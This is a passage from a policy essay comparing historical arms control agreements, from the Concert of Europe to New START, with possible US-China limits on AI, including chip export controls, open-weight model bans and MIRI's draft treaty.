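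By contrast, the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was good at working out what each Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s, both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American space shuttle, and the Americans couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it was harmless. The end of détente doesn't fully explain the failure, because the first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments still signed an agreement on missiles in June 1979.

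AI appears to fall in the worst cell of the table. The same model might help a bank find weaknesses in its own software or help an army attack someone else's, and an outside observer could not tell which. Inspectors would probably need access to the system's inner workings. Because companies and armed forces are adopting AI for many purposes, that access could expose secrets well beyond what the agreement covered. On this reasoning, an agreement to limit military AI would fail even if both governments wanted it. They might do better to agree to ban certain *actions*, whose effects are visible, though a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

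This is a strong argument against banning military AI while permitting civilian AI, but a weaker one against limiting both. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked this much more easily than a ban on military vehicles, but it would have done enormous damage to the economy. Similarly, if a rule limited all AI systems above some level of capability, inspectors would not have to tell military systems from civilian ones. But both countries would lose the civilian benefits, and any inspectors would still be working next to valuable secrets.

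Only some improvements in monitoring tools could help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes tools by how they affect the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing secrets. Tools that work from outside a country make agreements easier because they expose nothing new. So do tools that collect only what the agreement requires, if the inspected state can confirm this. For example, researchers are working on ways to check that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. But a tool that just gathers more information can make a government less willing to sign. AI could make verification more effective, and it could also make it easier to extract secrets from what inspectors collect.

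### When nuclear rivals managed to cooperate

The theory so far concerns what states can verify. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, looks more broadly at why some attempts at nuclear cooperation lasted. He finds that cooperation between great powers is likelier to last when neither expects to gain on the other, leaders are thinking about the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. He bases this on three early Cold War cases:

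| | Did one side expect to gain on the other? | Were leaders thinking long term? | Was cheating easy to hide? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | Yes | No | No | Soviet rejection |
| Pause in nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Yes | At first | Not at first, then yes | Collapse after nearly three years |
| NATO nuclear sharing, 1964–1966 | No | Yes | No | Article I of the NPT |

Dwight Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal would have let the superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union already knew where most American bases were, so it would have revealed much more than it learned. Eisenhower understood this and expected a propaganda victory if the Soviet leaders refused.

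When the pause in testing began, American experts were fairly confident that they could detect secret tests. By January 1959, data from the last American tests before the pause suggested that underground explosions would be easier to conceal than they had thought. The United States asked for more inspections, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three a year. In the spring of 1961, American intelligence still thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union had cheated, but fear that it might cheat was already weakening support for the pause. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing that September.

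The compromise on nuclear sharing left existing arrangements in Europe alone, and neither side could have hidden a major change to them.

The lasting success was a step towards denial, and both failures were attempts at mutual restraint. This fits the view that denial is easier, but three cases can't show which of the differences between them mattered. Both superpowers feared a West German bomb, and that common threat might explain the success just as well. The pause in testing also fits poorly with McDonnell's finding, because it lasted almost three years even though it favoured the United States, which was ahead in weapons technology. McDonnell admits that it is puzzling why the Soviet Union proposed it.

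The worked example suggests that patience makes cooperation easier only when the cheat's advantage would fade. If the agreement would last ten years, and a successful secret advance gives the cheat 10 for one year before both race at 1 a year, complying is worth 40 over the decade and successful cheating only 19. Complying is then better even if nobody is watching. But if the advance gives the cheat 10 every year, successful cheating is worth 100, and p has to be at least 2/3 for complying to be better, just as before. Thinking further ahead therefore won't reassure leaders who expect an early lead in AI to be permanent.

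### A difference of degree

Great powers can also cheat on denial. Suppose one power secretly attempts the earlier sale, worth 5. If the other finds out in time, which has probability p, the sale and the joint effort both collapse and the seller gets nothing. The seller expects 5 × (1 − p), so cheating brings no gain if p is at least 0.2. That is much easier to achieve than the 2/3 that the arms limit needed. But if trade with the third state were worth 12, denial would also need a p of 2/3. Iran's drones may have made it that valuable a partner for Russia after 2022.

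Denial can also require great powers to limit themselves, as the superpowers did when they gave up the right to hand nuclear weapons to their allies. Some mutual limits are easier to check than some denials. Britain, Japan and the United States restrained their construction of battleships for more than a decade without inspectors, because nobody could hide a battleship. Iraq was far weaker than any of them and had inspectors on its territory for years, yet the United States never became confident that Iraq had disarmed.

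## When have great powers accepted limits on their own arms?

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in November 1815, after defeating Napoleon, to meet regularly to discuss the peace of Europe, and they admitted France in 1818. The historian Paul Schroeder and the political scientist Robert Jervis both describe this Concert of Europe, the original concert of great powers, as a system in which the powers restrained themselves and one another. If they are right, a concert can restrain its own members and does not have to be directed only at outsiders, as the joint efforts over Syria and Iran were.

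The Concert mostly limited how its members used their armies. They expected one another not to take territory in Europe without the others' consent, and to bring serious disputes to a conference. When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, Tsar Alexander I had a large army and a good excuse for war, but he held back, partly because Austria and Britain objected. In 1827 Britain, France and Russia agreed to intervene together and promised not to seek territory or exclusive influence. Russia went to war with the Ottomans alone the next year and took some land, but it let the empire survive even though Russian troops were within reach of Constantinople. France showed similar restraint over Belgium, which revolted against Dutch rule in 1830. The French king refused the Belgian throne on his son's behalf. He later sent troops to drive out a Dutch army, then withdrew them under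 British pressure.

The powers had no inspectors and no court. Schroeder argues that they used alliances to control their own allies, because a government that had promised to consult its partners gave them a chance to stop it before it acted. A government that ignored all its partners risked their combined opposition.

They did not limit their armies. In 1816 Alexander proposed to Britain that the powers reduce their forces together. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, thought it too complicated to set a scale of forces for countries with such different frontiers and abilities to rearm, and the proposal led to no agreement.

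The Concert also acted against outsiders. Austrian troops crushed a revolution in Naples in 1821, and French troops crushed one in Spain in 1823. Britain rejected any general right to intervene, and the regular congresses ended. Jervis dates the Concert's strongest period to 1815–1823 and thinks a weaker version lasted until the Crimean War, when Britain and France fought Russia. By then the revolutions of 1848 had removed many of the leaders who remembered Napoleon from power, and France had a ruler, Napoleon III, who wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815.

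The powers may have restrained themselves mainly because they were exhausted and feared revolution, and the conferences may only have recorded what they would have done anyway. Jervis says that concerts form only after a large war against a state that tried to dominate the rest. The United States and China have not fought such a war together since 1945.

### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships against one another. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three scrap 66 large warships, built or under construction, with a total of nearly 1.9 million tons. The treaty they signed in February 1922 with France and Italy adopted most of his plan. It set these ceilings:

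| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new battleship for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons.

The United States gave up thirteen of the fifteen big ships it was building, though it finished two of them as aircraft carriers. The full programme might have given it the strongest battle fleet in the world. Britain accepted equality with the United States after generations with the largest navy, and cancelled four battlecruisers it had just ordered. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but settled for 60, as Hughes knew it would because American codebreakers had been reading its telegrams. In return, the United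 States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to attack Japan.

The treaty required each government to tell the others when it started and finished building a replacement ship. It had no inspectors, because battleships were hard to hide.

All three governments worried about money. Japan was spending almost half its budget on its armed forces, Congress was reluctant to pay for the rest of the American programme, and Britain had large war debts. Each wanted the ships but expected its rivals to match them.

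The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the naval powers competed in building them until the three largest agreed on cruiser limits in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the battleship limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Missiles and missile defences in 1972

In January 1967 Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about the arms race. Johnson was under pressure to build defences against Soviet missiles, and to build more missiles that could get through Soviet defences. If he did, the Soviet Union would do the same, and both would face "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. Perkovich's *No Losers* treats this letter as the start of the process that led to two agreements in May 1972.

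The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each superpower two missile-defence sites, which they later cut to one. Each site could have 100 interceptors, far too few to protect a whole country. The other agreement, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of missile launchers for five years. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) puts the limits for land-based intercontinental missiles at about 1,050 launchers for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. For missiles on submarines, it gives limits of 656 and 740, or 710 and 950 if the two sides dismantled older launchers.

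The superpowers destroyed very little under these agreements, but both gave up things they might have built. The United States gave up the chance to use its lead in missile-defence technology and accepted having fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union stopped rapidly expanding its land-based missile force.

Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. SALT I counted launchers partly because satellite images show silos but can't easily show how many warheads are on the missile inside. The agreement left warheads unlimited, and the Nixon administration was fitting several to each missile. The administration expected the United States to have around 3,200 such warheads after the agreement ran out in 1977. It also went ahead with work on a new land-based missile,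 a new submarine missile and a new bomber.

Nixon had hoped to bargain from strength. But in August 1969 the Senate approved money for his missile-defence system by only one vote, and after Vietnam he could not count on Congress to pay for a larger arsenal. He also wanted a diplomatic success before the 1972 election. The Soviet government wanted to stop the American defences and, in Cameron's account, to gain prestige from its growing power.

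Cameron also argues that the superpowers limited their own arms partly to preserve their joint dominance over other states, which complicates the contrast between denial and mutual limits. He sees SALT I as part of the same effort as the NPT to contain threats to that dominance, including the spread of nuclear weapons. In his account, the American modernisation that followed SALT I also helped, because it reassured allies that the United States could still protect them and so gave them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

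### A class of missiles in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warheads they carried. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Many of these were modern weapons. The Soviet SS-20, which entered service in the 1970s, was mobile and carried three warheads. The American Pershing II, which arrived in West Germany only in late 1983, could hit Soviet territory within minutes. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles, but hardly any of them could reach the United States, while the American ones threatened the Soviet Union. Both countries could keep the nuclear material from the warheads, and missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal.

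The treaty's inspectors monitored one missile factory in each country and watched the destruction. They could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that. The two governments also exchanged lists of their missiles and bases.

The American proposal that produced this result may not have been meant to succeed. In 1979, NATO had decided to answer the Soviet SS-20 by deploying American missiles while offering talks. In 1981 Richard Perle, a Pentagon official hawkish on the Soviet Union, persuaded Ronald Reagan to propose that neither side have any of these missiles. Perkovich describes this as a hawkish administration appearing to pursue arms control so that Congress would fund new weapons. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev surprised nearly everyone by agreeing, because he wanted the American Pershing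 missiles gone and the cost of the arms race reduced. Reagan faced large protests against the missiles, and Gorbachev was offering him the terms he had proposed.

### Chemical weapons

The first three agreements bound only the countries that negotiated them, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, was meant for every state to join. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, and the United States followed in 2023.

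International inspectors were present while the destruction plants operated, and they still routinely visit chemical factories. Declared stocks are therefore easy to check, but hidden ones are much harder, as Syria showed. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection of another.

The great powers had little need for chemical weapons. They had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and troops with good protective equipment can survive many chemical attacks. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, and in 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old stockpile, eight years before countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

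But the decision did require some sacrifice. The Reagan administration had fought Congress for years to get new "binary" shells, which mix two less dangerous chemicals in flight to form a nerve agent. The United States began making them in 1987, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush agreed with Gorbachev to stop production. Destroying the old weapons safely then cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

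The convention also denied chemical weapons to weaker states, which a deal among the great powers alone could not have done. For weaker states, these weapons are a cheap substitute for a nuclear bomb. A country with nuclear weapons therefore loses less from a universal ban on nerve gas than a country without them, so a rule that applies equally to everyone can still be a good deal for the great powers.

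### Did they want what they gave up?

| | Existing arms destroyed | Future arms forgone | Military value of what they gave up | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Dozens of older battleships | Most ships under construction; nearly all new ones for ten years | High for the new ships, low for the old | Easy without inspectors |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Very few | More launchers; nationwide missile defences | Moderate, and disputed at the time | Easy by satellite |
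| INF, 1987 | 2,692 missiles | Any replacements | High | Hard without inspectors |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | All declared stocks | All chemical weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Easy for declared stocks, hard for hidden ones |

A sceptic could say that great powers only give up weapons they no longer want. This is hard to disprove if the only evidence that a government didn't want a weapon is that it agreed to give it up. A fairer test is whether the government was still paying for the weapon shortly before the agreement.

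By that test, the sceptic is mostly right about chemical weapons but wrong about intermediate-range missiles, which both superpowers were still deploying in the 1980s. The navies of 1922 were also still building the ships they gave up. The evidence from 1972 is mixed. The Soviet Union was adding launchers quickly, but the United States was spending on warheads instead and had little interest in more launchers. It was also building missile defences, though the Senate had backed them by only one vote.

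A narrower objection is easier to defend, that great powers accept limits on one weapon when they can keep competing with another. Naval competition moved to cruisers after 1922, and missile competition moved to warheads after 1972. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere left underground tests legal. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

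Domestic politics encourages this. Perkovich explains that American presidents need their generals' support for arms control and usually get it by funding weapons the agreement doesn't cover. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using SALT to "sandbag the Congress" into more military spending. Barack Obama combined New START with a plan to modernise the whole American nuclear arsenal.

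The limits still have value despite this compensation. Perkovich estimates that the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000, and that the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each today, though not all of that reduction came from treaties. But limits on AI might leave less room for compensation. A navy that can't build battleships can build cruisers instead, but a government may see no substitute for the most capable AI system if it believes that system will decide every other competition.

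The precedents are also a weak guide to an American-Chinese agreement on AI because they show how the United States negotiates arms limits with a rival, but not how China does. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals. China has accepted the same chemical weapons ban as everyone else, but it has never negotiated a numerical limit on its nuclear forces with a rival.

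### Agreements between governments that distrust each other

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026), who co-authored the theory of inspections discussed earlier, finds that rivals are more likely to reach arms control agreements when political upheaval in one country makes the other less sure what to expect, even though agreement would seem likelier when they understand each other well. She has collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her list includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so mutual limits are rarer still.

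Vaynman describes two ways governments come to accept limits on their own arms. Governments that used to trust each other's restraint may *hedge* by writing down an informal understanding and adding light checks such as self-reporting. Governments that used to expect cheating may take a *risk* on an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections. If they remain convinced that the other side will cheat, they do not sign an agreement.

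The worked example from the previous section can show why doubt might help. There, racing was worth 1 to each power, mutual compliance was worth 4, and the victim of successful cheating got −10. Let q be the chance that the rival wants a secret advance so badly that it will cheat whatever the inspectors do. Suppose that inspectors catch nine cheats out of ten, after which both sides race, and that the secrets they see on their visits cost the inspected power 0.5. Then signing is worth:

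Without inspections: 4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q

With inspections: 4(1 − q) + q(0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10) − 0.5 = 3.5 − 4.1q

| Chance that the rival will cheat (q) | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections | Race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 1 | Deal without inspections |
| 0.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 1 | Deal with inspections |
| 0.9 | −8.6 | −0.2 | 1 | Race |

A government that was 90 per cent sure of being cheated would refuse to sign. If a new leader in the rival country lowered that estimate to 50 per cent, the government still wouldn't trust its rival, but it would do better to sign and inspect.

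Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987 Reagan met his advisers to decide how much verification to demand, and the advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the treaty, but she admits that precise accounts of the Soviet side are scarce. It's also hard to separate the effect of uncertainty about Gorbachev from the effect of Gorbachev himself, who wanted a deal far more than his predecessors had.

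If she is right, the changes of government that can undo an agreement, as with Iran, can also make one possible.

David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks arms control agreements are a mistake. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) starts from the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain but doesn't need them. It does need protection from Russia and China, but Trachtenberg argues that they are arming to overturn an international order the United States wants to preserve, so they won't accept limits that would stop them. He thinks the United States should keep talking to both but should not expect negotiations to produce anything.

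Trachtenberg's main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials believed that if they left their cities undefended, the Soviet Union would have no reason to build a huge missile force. But after signing, the Soviets carried out their greatest build-up of missiles suited to attacking American forces. He also points to a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating, including on the INF Treaty.

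The Soviet build-up happened, but Trachtenberg leaves out that Nixon's government was adding thousands of warheads under the same agreements and had no intention of stopping. Both sides looked for an advantage wherever the text allowed it. This is evidence that SALT I was too narrow, but only weak evidence that the Soviet Union was a uniquely bad partner.

The parties to an agreement don't have to share a goal, and his assumption that they must is the larger problem. In 1972 the Soviet Union wanted prestige and an end to American missile defences, and Nixon wanted to stop a build-up that he couldn't match. In 1922 Japan wanted security in the western Pacific and the United States wanted to save money. In both cases they could trade because they wanted different things. The INF Treaty eliminated an entire class of missiles while the Soviet Union was still an adversary, and those missiles stayed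 destroyed after the treaty collapsed.

Trachtenberg's argument is more convincing for a government that thinks it can win an arms race, because the agreements of 1922 and 1972 depended on both sides believing that racing would leave them no better off.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It took effect in 2011, and the two governments extended it for five years in 2021. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's information exchanges in 2023.

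No new limits have replaced New START. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits for a time. Trump turned him down, according to Daryl Kimball's editorial for the Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), but Russian officials say the United States never replied. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Even if that deal existed, the six months ended in August, and by December there were still no negotiations.

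Some older arrangements survive. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches, and each runs a centre staffed day and night for urgent messages. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure the Kremlin that their military alert was not aimed at Russia. These measures make an accidental war less likely, but they don't limit anyone's weapons.

The Trump administration wants any new treaty to include China, which has refused for years, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Just before the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons in return. "It's a hard thing to do for me," he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*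 (2026). Hughes faced the same problem with Japan in 1921, since equal limits seem unfair to the power with more weapons and unequal limits seem unfair to the power with fewer.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes that the United States, Russia and China all promise to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which would avoid the problem for now. China would probably remain below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it would give up very little. But the promise would be voluntary and might not last without a way to check compliance.

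The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), agreed in Shenzhen and published in full by Xinhua, repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It is firmer about an outside body that might restrain the leaders, declaring that the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. The declaration commits the three powers to no restraint, whereas the members of the old Concert at least promised one another not to seize territory. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. A week later his aide Yuri Ushakov said that no separate three-way talks on nuclear risks were planned yet, the Russian news agency Bashinform reported.

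## Which AI limits would bind the United States and China, and which would bind others?

Syria had made the chemical weapons that the great powers took away, and Iran had enriched its own uranium. With advanced AI, most of the dangerous products would come from American and Chinese companies, so even an agreement to keep them from others would start at home. How much it would cost the two countries depends on the measure. Existing and proposed measures fall into four groups:

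| Measure | Examples | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Protection against theft; tests before release; no free downloads of dangerous models | Security bills, slower launches, lost customers | The same, and more of its free models |
| Keeping chips or models from third states | The Secure Chips Agreement | Chip sales; goodwill in the countries it refuses | Future chip sales; influence through free models |
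| One great power denying technology to the other | American chip controls on China | Sales to Chinese customers; paperwork for its own firms; possible retaliation | Computing power; time |
| Mutual limits on training, research or deployment | The MIRI draft; Plan A | Its lead; the benefits of better AI; secrets that inspectors see | Its chance to overtake; the same benefits and secrets |

The American chip controls aren't denial in the sense that applied to Syria and Iran, because one great power imposes them on another.

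### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

Neither the United States nor China has reason to want terrorists to get expert help with a biological weapon. Protecting models against theft is the least controversial way to prevent this, since a company that can keep out criminals is also harder for a rival state to steal from. But such security is expensive, and in 2024 no AI company had security likely to stop organised cybercriminals or disloyal employees, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

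Criminals can also use a company's ordinary products. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually refuse to let a company release a model until independent testers had found it safe enough. The company would lose sales during every month of testing and might lose customers to a foreign competitor that skipped the tests. The United States and China would therefore each hesitate to impose strict tests unless the other did too.

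Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download their trained parameters (weights), run them on their own hardware and retrain them to remove the safeguards. Most of the leading developers of these models are now Chinese, including DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi, although OpenAI has published weights too.

Nobody could undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model, as Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window*. Training one of the most capable models of its time may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a dangerous one, so a serious ban would cover some models that seem harmless when they are released.

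A ban on publishing such models would work like a mutual limit for the United States and China, even though it sounds like denial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a strong model brings its home country 3 in sales and influence, and that the resulting misuse does 2 worth of harm to every country. If both publish, each gains 3 and loses 2 twice, ending at −1. If neither publishes, both are at 0. But each does better by publishing, whatever the other does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −1 instead of −2 if the other publishes.

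Suppose publishing is worth 5 to China, because its companies depend on it more. If both countries publish, China ends up at 1 and the United States at −1. China would then be worse off under a ban, and the United States would have to offer it something else to get it to agree.

Such a ban would at least be easy to monitor, because a company can't win many users with a model nobody knows about. But if one side broke its promise, the other could do little except publish its own models, which would make the misuse worse.

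### Keeping chips from third states

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is a kind of NPT for AI chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would certify how each country regulates its AI developers, and countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. The scheme would start by giving each of these chips a unique number and recording it in a registry. It would then add random audits and records of who has held each chip, and later require checking features built into the chips.

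A cartel of a few governments could cut off nearly everyone else's supply of AI chips. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips.

The participating governments would lose chip sales and have to regulate their own companies. Belfield imagines developers reporting large training runs in advance and eventually needing a regulator's approval. So the plan is less lopsided than the NPT, which exempts the nuclear powers' weapons from inspection. But he also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the most advanced training in a joint project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to that project's last phase. China might reasonably see itself as one of the countries the plan was meant to restrain.

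Without China's help, the scheme would have the weakness that India exploited in the 1950s, when it played nuclear suppliers off against one another. A country that couldn't buy American chips could try to buy Chinese ones, or download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on the few chips it had. Joint denial would require China to turn down chip customers just as its industry was becoming able to supply them, and to withhold models its companies now give away.

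The United States has already backed away from one broad scheme of this kind. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and restricted the export of some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. This suggests that the United States found the drawbacks of rationing chips to most of the world too great, though Trump might have wanted to scrap a Biden policy anyway.

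### American controls on China

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described its early controls as a way to stop China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The aims later broadened. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*, says rules from December 2024 aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry.

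Chinese companies could get around these controls by renting American chips in other countries, so on 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop them. (BIS (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it.) A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or about twenty other places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote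 access to advanced SI chips*.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a firm in Singapore whose parent company is in Beijing. The parent's location brings the deal under the rule, and 1,000 chips is over the limit. If the chips haven't been shipped yet, the supplier needs a licence. If they are already in Malaysia and the firm is a new customer, the data centre needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

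BIS also now requires licences to send advanced chips to non-American recipients in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks the risk of diversion is high. So when one great power tries to hold back another, its controls also restrict third states.

The limit on renting computing power to Chinese customers also binds American companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that it has no exception for data centres they run abroad. The law firm also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS used to tell cloud companies that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed. In announcing the rule, BIS took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed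 it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

The next day, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quoted Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar, who described American policy as "technological containment". State media would be unlikely to quote anyone who disagreed, but American lawyers had already described the 2024 rules in much the same way.

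These controls give China a reason to distrust an American offer of joint denial. For example, the United States might propose an international registry of AI chips to keep them from terrorists. It would make that proposal whether it was worried about terrorists or wanted to find out where China keeps its smuggled chips, so the Chinese government couldn't tell the motive from the proposal alone.

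In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear policy. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

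But distrust has not ended China's interest in cooperation. Global Times (2026) reported that three days after BIS released the rule, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The United States could also relax the controls in return for Chinese limits, as the six powers lifted sanctions in return for Iran's. China would have to believe that the relief would last, though, and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal makes that harder.

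### The MIRI draft agreement

Some researchers want the United States and China to limit their own AI as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, offer a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with current methods. The researchers want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

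An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The main cap is on the total number of calculations, or FLOP, that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers are free to train.

The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train some existing models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figures, or 20 times the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

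The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 chips would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But better methods have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only about 4 × 10²² after three years, and the same 16 chips could train it in a month in an unmonitored building.

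This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would lead towards superintelligence, while allowing narrower work, on self-driving cars for example. The research ban would be much harder to check than the cap on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible tools, including interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers and software that reviews a company's code. But it cites a study which found that researchers had used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Governments could instead monitor researchers, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but that would stop working once AI systems did most of the research.

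Inspectors would enter data centres to check how companies were using their chips. This raises the transparency-security trade-off again, because the same buildings may hold company secrets or military systems. Barnett describes a last resort in which each side switches off its chips and lets its rival confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors would then learn much less, but the owners could not use the chips at all.

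Scher and colleagues say their agreement would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI, risk exposing sensitive information and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be intolerable. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

### Plan A and "The Closing Window"

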